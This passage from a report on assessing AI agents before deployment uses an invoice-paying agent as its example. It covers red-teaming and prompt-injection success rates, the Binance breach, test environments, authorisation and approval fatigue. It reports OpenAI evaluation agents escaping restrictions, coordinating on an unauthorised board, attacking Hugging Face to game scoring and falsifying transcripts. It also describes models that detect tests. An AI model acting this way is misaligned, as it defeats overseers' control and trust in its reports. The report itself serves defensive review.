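Binance published a longer account on 3 November. According to Greig's *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026), the breach began in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. The security team found the malware and replaced the device, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer and other developers. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) describes a fake recruitment process in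 which an engineer downloaded a malicious coding test. The attackers then moved between developers' devices until they reached a service that authorises transactions. The internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of the engineers who work on Binance's wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

Binance says that attackers misused its AI tooling as a step in the theft. As Makhana Mornings points out, its report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself, and Binance's account of the theft was still subject to investigation and independent review. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blame a North Korean group; North Korea denies responsibility. That dispute is about who stole the money, while the description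 of the tool's role comes from Binance.

Employees' "vibe coding", which means having an AI write code from plain descriptions, was one part of the long campaign behind the Binance theft. The headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) treats it as the cause, but Binance's chief executive said the theft didn't result from "one mistake or one breach".

A narrower argument is that Binance's own AI tool was the only new part of the attack, since the other steps needed no AI. This is convincing for the fake interviews and malicious downloads, which are old techniques. The last step is harder to judge, because Binance also lists an "advanced transaction-authorisation method" among the attackers' techniques.

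Binance's first investigation found no evidence that any wallet's private key, which controls its funds, had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need a key, because they could submit withdrawals through a service that could already authorise them. A threat model that covered only stolen keys would have missed this path, just as one that covered only stolen bank passwords would miss the invoice agent's redirected payment. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). A company with a similar internal tool would need to trace what an attacker could reach through it from any engineer's laptop, and identify which control outside the tool would stop a withdrawal.

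## Testing an agent before approval

A threat model lists the control that should block each harmful path, but the reviewer still has to check that each control works and find out how the agent behaves when no control stops it.

### Four kinds of test

The table shows four kinds of test for the invoice agent. In red-teaming, people or other AI models play the attacker. In a shadow trial, the agent works on real cases, but the harness records its actions without carrying them out.

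| Test | How it would work for the invoice agent | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Ask the payment system to pay $5,000.01, or to pay the same invoice twice | Whether one tool or control follows its rule | Harm that arises only when the agent combines tools |
| Whole-task simulation | Let the agent process complete invoices with a copied mailbox, copied records and a pretend bank | How often the agent does ordinary work correctly, and by what steps | Situations that nobody thought to simulate |
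| Red-teaming | Try to trick the agent into paying the wrong account | Which attacks work and how much effort they take | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |
| Shadow trial | Give the agent live invoices while clerks make the actual payments | How the agent's decisions compare with the clerks' | Rare attacks, and what would have happened after each action |

Component tests require the fewest resources, but they rely on assumptions that don't hold for agents. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) list five in *Beyond Component Testing*: that repeating a test gives the same result, that evidence about the parts supports claims about the whole, that requirements can be written as exact inputs and outputs, that testers can reproduce the operating conditions, and that software that is correct before release stays correct. They still consider component tests necessary.

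To decide whether a run has passed, a tester has to examine the agent's steps as well as the final result. An agent that pays invoices may reasonably check the purchase order before or after the supplier's record, so the tester can't require one exact sequence. But the tester can fail any run in which the agent pays an account whose details it changed itself, even if the money reaches the right supplier.

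Mirto and colleagues mapped 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. The largest group, 105 papers, was mainly about behaviour. Only 14 were mainly about whether a system stays valid over time, so a reviewer will find little research on when a test result expires. These counts don't measure the quality of the research, and one person did all the screening.

A shadow trial uses the most realistic inputs, but it becomes less realistic as soon as the agent acts. If the harness records a payment without making it, it has to return an invented confirmation, or the agent may try to pay again. Because no money is sent, no supplier will complain if the agent gets a payment wrong. The agent also reads real bank details, so the harness has to intercept every route by which those details could leave the company.

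*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a shadow trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers for money laundering. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Simulated tests then exposed the fault, a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The fault was in the system's configuration, so testing the model alone would probably not have revealed it.

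### Writing enough test cases

People can write only a limited number of test cases by hand, so Tuan and Sanyal use software to generate them from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, rules and limits. For each regulation, the software produces at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should reject a violation. For a numerical limit, the software adds cases just above and below the threshold.

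They also write an "operational envelope" for the agent, listing its permitted actions, subject areas and degree of autonomy, the conditions that must always hold, and the regulations that apply. A run complies only if every step stays inside the envelope. The agent then receives one of three verdicts: approved, conditional or rejected.

In a pilot covering financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare, Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios generated from an ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, while those built around invented types of user covered 33.1%. The same pattern appeared with three families of models, but the ontology's advantage over asking a model to write test cases was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A company should therefore try asking a model directly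 before paying somebody to build an ontology.

Even the ontology missed more than half of the requirements. Coverage also describes the test cases rather than the agent's performance, so an agent could fail every case in a suite with full coverage.

### NVIDIA's test of its research assistant

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues from the chip company NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera tested an assistant made by NVIDIA. The assistant searches a collection of documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report.

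Ghosh and colleagues tested such an assistant by inserting malicious text directly into its search results. If a tester instead plants a malicious document for the search to find and the attack fails, the tester doesn't know whether the model resisted it or the search never found the document. In other scenarios, Ghosh and colleagues put the attack in the user's request. They measured the attack's effect after the first summary, after the refinement and in the final report.

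The test used 22 scenarios, such as adding a phishing link or reporting false financial figures. Each scenario had 21 attacks, and each attack was run five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. Each run received three scores between 0 (no effect) and 1 (complete success), which gave 6,930 scores. People wrote the first attacks, and automated tools produced variations on them.

The average score fell from 0.38 in the first summary to 0.17 in the final report when the attack came from the search results, but rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44, when it came from the user. Repeated rewriting evidently removed some of the planted text but did not weaken a harmful request from the user. This effect would do little to protect the invoice agent, which may pay as soon as it has read the email and has no later draft in which to drop the instruction.

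At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. Ghosh and colleagues then told the assistant not to include links or text unrelated to the topic, and retested four scenarios in which it had done badly. The attacks' average score fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in each of the four. An instruction in the prompt can make an attack less likely to work, but it can't rule one out. The study didn't measure whether the instruction made the reports less useful.

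Another AI model, GPT-4.1, judged most of the results. Ghosh and colleagues compared its scores with people's on 99 reports. The scores matched exactly on 76.8% of the reports, while GPT-4.1 scored the attack too low on 14.1% and too high on 9.1%. The invoice agent's tester can mostly avoid these errors by checking the pretend bank's records to see which account received the money.

The assistant followed a fixed sequence of steps, and its tools could only search and read. The study therefore shows how planted text spreads through a system, but not how often an agent with tools that can make changes would misuse them.

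### How often prompt injection succeeds

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) showed how much an agent's measured hijacking rate depends on which attacks the testers use. CAISI, a centre within NIST, tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models, in a simulated office. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments.

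Repeated attempts helped the attacker too. CAISI's average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The model it tested is no longer current, but later tests still show both effects.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against each model. The models differed sharply in how often they failed, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with attacks that have beaten the most resistant models.

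Anthropic publishes success rates in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The table below gives some of the 2026 figures. The February figures come from the technology site VentureBeat, the June figures from the agency Digital Applied (2026), and the July figures from the news site The Decoder, which took them from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Setting | Attacker's success rate |
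|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Web browsing in Anthropic's own software, 129 scenarios | 0% |
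| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The attack success rates for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, so a single figure for a model is of little use without the setting and the number of attempts. Newer models do better on the same tests. On Gray Swan's test, the rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. If the invoice agent matched Opus 5's rate and 100 attackers each made 15 attempts, about two of the attackers would succeed.

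These are a developer's figures for its own products, although Gray Swan's test is external. Anthropic has since released newer models, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in their November system card. Reviewers should look up the rates for the exact version in use, then measure them again with their own company's harness and tools, because no published test setting matches an agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays invoices.

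### What a clean test result proves

Small failure rates add up over a long task. Suppose the invoice agent takes 40 steps to process an invoice, has an independent 0.5% chance of failing at each step, and fails the task if any step fails. The chance that the task fails is then 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. That is roughly 1,450 of the 8,000 invoices it handles in a month. To keep task failures to 1%, the agent could fail at no more than about one step in 4,000.

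The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or it may misread an invoice at the start and get every later step wrong. The calculation shows why a good score on single steps can be misleading, but running complete tasks gives a better estimate of how often the agent will succeed.

Suppose the tester runs 300 complete invoices and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the tester may have been lucky. To find a 95% upper bound, the tester looks for the failure rate p at which 300 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

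(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

At 95% confidence, 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, or 80 failures among 8,000 invoices a month. If each failure sent $5,000 to the wrong account, the company would lose $400,000 a month. When no run fails, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so 30 clean runs give a bound of about 10%. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Anthropic's result of 0% over 129 browsing scenarios gives a bound of about 2.3%, if those scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet.

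The tester has to set the number of runs beforehand. Somebody who keeps running batches of 300 until one has no failures will eventually get such a batch, even from an agent that fails 1% of the time. The test invoices must also vary as much as real ones do, since 300 runs on one invoice mostly show how the agent handles that invoice.

If every attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The actual rate was 78.6%, which suggests that nearly every attempt failed in some scenarios, while in others an early attempt succeeded. An average would hide these differences, so the tester should report results for domestic invoices, foreign invoices and changes of bank details separately.

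CAISI makes a similar recommendation for harmful tasks. Its 57% average success rate covered sending a harmless email, running a malicious program, and stealing a user's largest files. A low success rate for the most damaging task may matter more to the person approving the agent than a high rate for a trivial one.

### Attackers who adapt and models that recognise a test

Both calculations assume that the agent will meet cases like those in the test, in similar proportions, but an attacker doesn't choose emails at random. If one wording in 10,000 fools the invoice agent, 300 random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day. This is how the attack success rate in CAISI's test could rise from 11% to 81% without any change to the model.

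Red-teaming shows the least that attackers can do, and real attackers may be able to do more. The test report should state how many people took part, how long they worked and how many attempts they made. Finding no successful attack in a month is stronger evidence of security than finding none in an afternoon, and the approving official needs to compare the testers' effort with what a real fraudster would put in.

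To test a control outside the model, the tester can assume the attack on the model has worked. A short program can take the model's place and request the harmful action every time, such as a payment to an account whose details changed that morning. If the payment system refuses, the company knows the control works even when the agent is completely deceived.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Invented supplier names, a bank that confirms every payment instantly and 300 invoices with the same date could all reveal the test. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, asked NIST to support methods for dealing with this "evaluation awareness".

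If the agent is careful in simulations but careless with real invoices, running 3,000 simulations instead of 300 will only make the wrong result look more precise. Testers can make simulations more convincing by basing them on old invoices with the names changed. They can also compare the results with a shadow trial, in which the emails are real. A large difference would be a warning, but similar results wouldn't prove that the agent will behave the same way once its payments go through.

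### Why the test environment needs its own review

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, under restrictions meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed those restrictions without anyone directing them to. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

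OpenAI had also meant to keep these agents apart from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

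The agents were trying to pass their test, and many had been given impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but both accounts describe attempts to cheat.

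Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept looking for a way to deceive the scoring software, because they expected it to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the software had no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but those on call advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI took an affected system offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations two days later. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI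 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

OpenAI had left its production safeguards off to measure what the models could do. It also was not running its software for monitoring models' written reasoning on these evaluations, although it used that software on most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

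METR's account has limits too. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to analyse over a thousand long transcripts, though METR says these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

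Other companies had similar escapes that summer, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. A company testing an invoice agent faces a much smaller danger, because it has no reason to ask the agent to attack software or to switch off its safeguards. But its test environment could still send real money or real emails, so the reviewer should check a few things before the first run:

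- **Connections:** The test credentials should open only copies of the company's systems, and the pretend bank should have no link to a real one.
- **Shared services:** Anything that several test runs can write to may carry information between them, so each run should start from a clean copy.
- **A way to stop:** Some test invoices should have no valid purchase order. The agent should pass by reporting the problem, and the scoring should not reward it for finding a way round.
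- **Records:** The pretend bank and the harness should keep logs that the agent can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.
- **Supervision:** Monitoring should run during tests, and a named person should have the power to stop them. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

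The tester also has to decide which safeguards to leave on. After the incident, OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's harness and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than 100-fold. A test without those safeguards would therefore greatly overstate the product's risk. For the invoice agent, the main tests should use the exact harness, instructions and controls that the company plans to deploy. These tests would show little about what the agent could do if the safeguards failed. If the company also wants to know that, it should test the agent without them in a more tightly isolated environment.

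## Limiting what the agent is authorised to do

Tests can show whether a limit works, but somebody first has to decide what the agent may do and where to enforce that decision.

### Why a valid credential is not enough

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether they are allowed what they ask for. The payment system could accept the unauthorised subscription renewal because a valid credential mainly establishes identity.

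The problem gets worse if the agent signs in as an employee. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes this as a common shortcut and a bad idea in all contexts. If the agent uses a clerk's login to change a supplier's bank details, the log records the change under the clerk's name, so the company can't tell whether the clerk, the agent or a fraudster who deceived the agent was responsible. The agent also gets all the clerk's other access, perhaps including payroll, and the company can't suspend the login without locking out the clerk.

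An agent can end up using a person's identity without anyone planning it. Employees often install agents on their own computers, where the agents run under the employees' accounts. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an agent ask the user for more information partway through a task. NIST warns that the agent could ask for a password, and MCP's documentation advises against using this feature for sensitive information.

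Giving the agent its own permanent API key solves only part of this problem. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use it, it usually gives access to everything the service offers, and people often leave it unprotected in configuration files and logs.

OpenAI recommends giving each agent a separate identity that combines several facts, including its software components, the running copy and the current task. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying the identity to a digital signature of the agent's current code and model, and checking it at every critical operation, so that an altered agent would fail the check. This method suits software that the company runs itself. With a hosted model, the company would have to trust the vendor to report the version correctly.

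### One invoice, step by step

Limits on what an agent is authorised to do rely mostly on two existing technologies, OAuth and workload identity. OAuth is a standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. When somebody lets a travel app read their calendar, for instance, the calendar service can issue the app a token, a piece of data that records what the app may do. Workload identity works like a login for a running program. The infrastructure that runs the program certifies its identity cryptographically, so the program doesn't need a stored password. SPIFFE is one framework for issuing such identities.

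Here is how task-scoped authority might work for one invoice, following the sequence that OpenAI describes:

1. A clerk signs in with their own account and asks the agent to pay an invoice for $3,200.
2. Ordinary software creates a task token. It records the clerk, the running copy of the agent, the purchase order and the $3,200 limit.
3. When the model requests the payment, the harness exchanges the task token for a credential. The service that issues the credential first checks the agent's workload identity. The credential works only at the payment system, for one payment, for five minutes. It never enters the prompt, so planted text can't persuade the model to reveal it.
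4. The payment system checks that the credential is genuine, current and meant for this system. It then compares the request with the permitted order and amount, and would refuse to pay $3,500.
5. The credential expires after the payment or after five minutes, whichever comes first. The task token expires when the invoice is closed. The log connects the clerk, the agent, the task and the payment.

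If the agent tried to renew the subscription while handling this invoice, the payment system would refuse, because the credential covers a different order. But if the renewal notice arrived as a separate invoice and matched an old order, the software could issue a valid credential for paying it.

The invoice agent normally starts work when an email arrives, without a clerk's involvement, so anyone who knows the address can start a task. If the agent fills in the token by copying the supplier and amount from the email, the sender sets the limits. The software should instead take the supplier and amount from the company's own purchase orders.

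A false notice of new bank details would fail if the agent's only task were paying invoices, because the token for that task doesn't allow edits to supplier records. It could still succeed if the company also had a task for updating supplier records that an email could start. A reviewer therefore needs to examine every type of task that can produce a token, and what can start each one.

Basic OAuth tokens are often too coarse for these rules. A token might allow "payments" without specifying an amount or a supplier. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can carry such details. It also points to transaction tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to narrow the authority each time one agent passes work to another. Another extension requires the holder to prove they have a secret key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. In September,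 NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. According to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project would run at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. The proposed topics are distinguishing agents from people, controlling their access, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions and tracking the sources of their data. The first phase would cover agents inside an organisation, which includes the invoice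 agent but not a supplier's agent that sends it invoices.

Booth and colleagues also asked the public how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take. OAuth can be used to grant narrow permissions, but it provides no method for choosing them.

Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST drew on them in its August post, arguing that most bad practices around agents are old ones, such as shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad access. NIST promised a second post on the principles of durable design, and in October Booth published design tenets for the systems that manage agents' identities. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments, and NCCoE takes feedback continuously. NCCoE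 still describes the project as potential, so a company that wants a tested example to copy may have to wait.

Many organisations' systems also lag behind the standards. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that people and agents expect finely detailed access control from systems that are still maturing. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government has no unified way to establish AI agents' identities across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

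### Where to put a limit

A company can limit an agent in five main places:

| Place | Example for the invoice agent | If the model is mistaken or manipulated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | A line in the prompt forbidding payments above $5,000 | May fail | The model has to follow it |
| The harness | Code that rejects any payment call above $5,000 | Holds for calls that go through the harness | A shell or another tool may reach the payment system directly |
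| A gateway, a separate service that inspects tool calls | Only approved tools and actions get through | Holds if the agent has no other route | It may lack business facts, such as whether somebody has already paid the invoice |
| The network | The agent's machine can connect only to the systems it needs | Holds for all other destinations | It can't tell a good payment from a bad one |
| The affected system | The payment system refuses any payment above $5,000 | Holds whichever route the request takes | It protects only that system |

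The last four work only if the agent can't change them. An agent that can edit files on its own machine may be able to edit the harness's settings, and one with an administrator's credential for the payment system could raise its own limit. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a flaw or find a forgotten credential that gives it more. So the company has to restrict the agent's own credentials and also clean up old ones elsewhere.

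An agent can take unsanctioned actions without escaping its sandbox if the sandbox allows more than intended. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which this happened on the live internet.

The best place to limit payments is the payment system itself, because it has the amount, the account and the payment history. But an outside service may offer only full access or none, and its customers can't add their own rules. The best available place is then a gateway between the agent and the service, provided that only the gateway has the credential for the service.

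Stating the limit in the agent's instructions is still worthwhile, because the agent will then run into it less often and fewer invoices will go to a clerk. But the reviewer shouldn't count an instruction as reducing the maximum completed effect (the worst outcome possible before another independent decision).

### Turning "within the task" into a rule

Software can enforce a rule only if somebody writes it in a form that software can evaluate. *Policy Cards*, the proposed format for an agent's rules, splits each rule into a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect. The effect is to allow the action, deny it or escalate it to somebody else. For the invoice agent, the rules might begin like this:

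| Subject | Action | Resource | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Pay | Invoice with an open purchase order | Within the order's remaining balance and no more than $5,000 | Allow |
| Invoice agent | Pay | Renewal or new contract | Always | Escalate |
| Invoice agent | Edit | Supplier's bank details | Always | Deny |

An exception must include its approver, a reason and a time limit. The format comes with a program that rejects cards with missing sections or impossible dates. It can't check whether a rule is wise, so it would accept a limit of $5 million as well as one of $5,000.

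Because the card "sits with the agent", its legal-looking rules are easy to overestimate. If only the model reads the card, the rules are instructions that may fail like any others. They are enforced when separate software checks each request against them. A reviewer given such a card should ask which program blocks forbidden payments, and then test it.

The second rule in the table is the hardest to enforce. A payment request contains an amount, an account and an order number, but these don't show whether the payment starts a new contract. A payment system also cannot enforce an instruction like "Pay only what the task requires", even though an employee would understand it.

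The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes binding an agent's permissions to an intent that a person has declared. This would help if the declaration were specific, such as paying one invoice against one order. A broad declaration such as "Handle this month's invoices" would help much less, because someone or something would still have to translate it into amounts, suppliers and actions. A model could do this before the agent reads any emails, so that text planted in them couldn't affect the translation, but the model could still misunderstand the request.

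The company can often replace a judgement about purpose with a check of a fact that another system already records. For example, it could block the agent from paying until staff have recorded that the goods or service arrived. The renewal would then fail, because nobody has received next year's service. Every legitimate prepaid subscription would also fail, and a clerk would have to handle those. The rule is cruder than the judgement it replaces, but software can enforce it and a tester can check it in a few minutes.

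### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

One objection to strict limits is that companies use agents to handle cases nobody planned for. If every permitted action needs a rule, the agent may become an expensive version of conventional software. Staff who keep running into refusals may also connect their own agents. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. It gives no figures for how often this happens, but it is plausible, since people already work around office IT restrictions.

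The objection is more serious the more ordinary work the limits block. If they stop 5% of the 400 daily invoices, and each stopped invoice takes a clerk ten minutes, the clerks have 20 invoices to handle and a little over three hours of work a day. If the limits stop 30%, the clerks have 120 invoices and 20 hours of work, and the accounts department will reasonably question whether the agent was worth buying.

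During a trial, a company can count the requests a rule refuses and check how many were legitimate. If most were, the rule is too restrictive. OpenAI advises showing operators which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. It also suggests starting with a clearly defined purpose and expanding the agent's access as the company gathers evidence that the limits work.

Limits can be tighter on some actions than on others. The invoice agent can choose how to read an invoice, which orders to compare and in what sequence, since mistakes there do little harm. It needs much less freedom over where the money goes. For open-ended work such as programming, where nobody can list the useful actions beforehand, the company can let the agent do almost anything inside an isolated copy of the code and restrict what leaves that copy.

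Limiting what an agent is authorised to do will block some useful actions. An agent that can't renew a subscription will occasionally let one lapse, and work may stop for an afternoon. For most companies, that is a smaller problem than an agent agreeing to contracts that nobody approved.

### A daily cap for the invoice agent

If the company caps the agent's payments at $50,000 a day and the payment system enforces the cap, the agent can make only ten payments of $5,000 before the daily check, instead of 400. The most it can pay out in a day falls from $2 million to $50,000, regardless of which model it uses or how well it resists attack.

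The cap may prevent the agent from paying every invoice, because $50,000 covers all 400 only if they average $125 or less. If 300 of the invoices average $100 and the other 100 average $2,000, the agent can pay all the small ones for $30,000 and ten of the larger ones for $20,000. It can still match the remaining 90 and prepare them for payment, but a clerk has to release them. A company with larger invoices might choose a higher cap and accept a larger possible loss.

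The $50,000 figure is right only if the cap covers all the agent's copies and sub-agents together. Otherwise, each may get its own $50,000. The agent also needs its own identity, because the payment system can't count payments the agent makes under a clerk's login. If the cap resets at midnight and the clerk checks payments at 5 p.m., the agent could send $50,000 in the evening and another $50,000 the next morning, or $100,000 between checks. The company can prevent this by resetting the cap only when the clerk has finished the check.

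The cap does little against slow fraud. The redirected payments in the earlier example cost $48,000 over four weeks, which would be well within the cap. If the daily check kept missing the false accounts, the agent could lose up to $1 million in a month of 20 working days. Stopping such fraud requires a control on changes to bank details.

A spending limit also does not protect data. The agent can read suppliers' bank details and can leak some of them in the reference text of a one-dollar payment. The payment system could prevent this by generating the reference from the invoice number. The supplier database could also let the agent check whether an account number matches the one on file without showing it the number on file. Even then, the invoices would still contain bank details, and if an outside company hosts the model, the harness sends that company whatever the agent reads.

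A spending cap does not prevent harmful actions that involve little or no money. The agent could still enter a wrong address in a supplier's record, or pay $200 to renew a contract that binds the company for three years.

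## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

Software can't always detect whether a $200 payment will bind the company to a three-year contract. For such cases, reviewers often require a person's approval as a condition of using the agent, so the agent can prepare a payment but a clerk has to release it. This protects the company only if the clerk notices and refuses bad payments, which studies from 2026 suggest people often fail to do.

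### Why people approve almost everything

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for approval. The gap suggests that they read plans more critically than single commands, though they may sometimes reject a plan only because they want something different.

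Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to requests after facing many of them.

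The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Each also saw only one dangerous command, so the people who had answered 50 requests may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic reviewer. A real accounts clerk might do much better than 13.6%, but a company shouldn't assume so without checking.

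In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of programming agents that damaged, lost or leaked files, or had flaws that would let this happen. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports had both problems). The harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome is known.

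Zhong and colleagues explain why users approve everything. One session can produce hundreds of requests, and each shows a command instead of its effect. A request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. If reading the requests doesn't help and refusing them stops the work, many users will sensibly turn them off.

The 290 reports don't measure how often approval fails, because nobody files a report when a careful user refuses in time. Weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 of the reported cases, about twice as many as user review did, so better approval requests would have solved only part of the problem.

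For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests and surveyed 107 others. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing. These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

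Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People seem to save their attention for requests that look dangerous, which is a reason to send them only a few requests and to make sure the dangerous ones don't look routine.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also decide once, in advance, what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

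The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions by itself and passed the rest to the participant. People in the third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Case by case | Automatic review first | User-written rules |
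|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the case-by-case group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automatic group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

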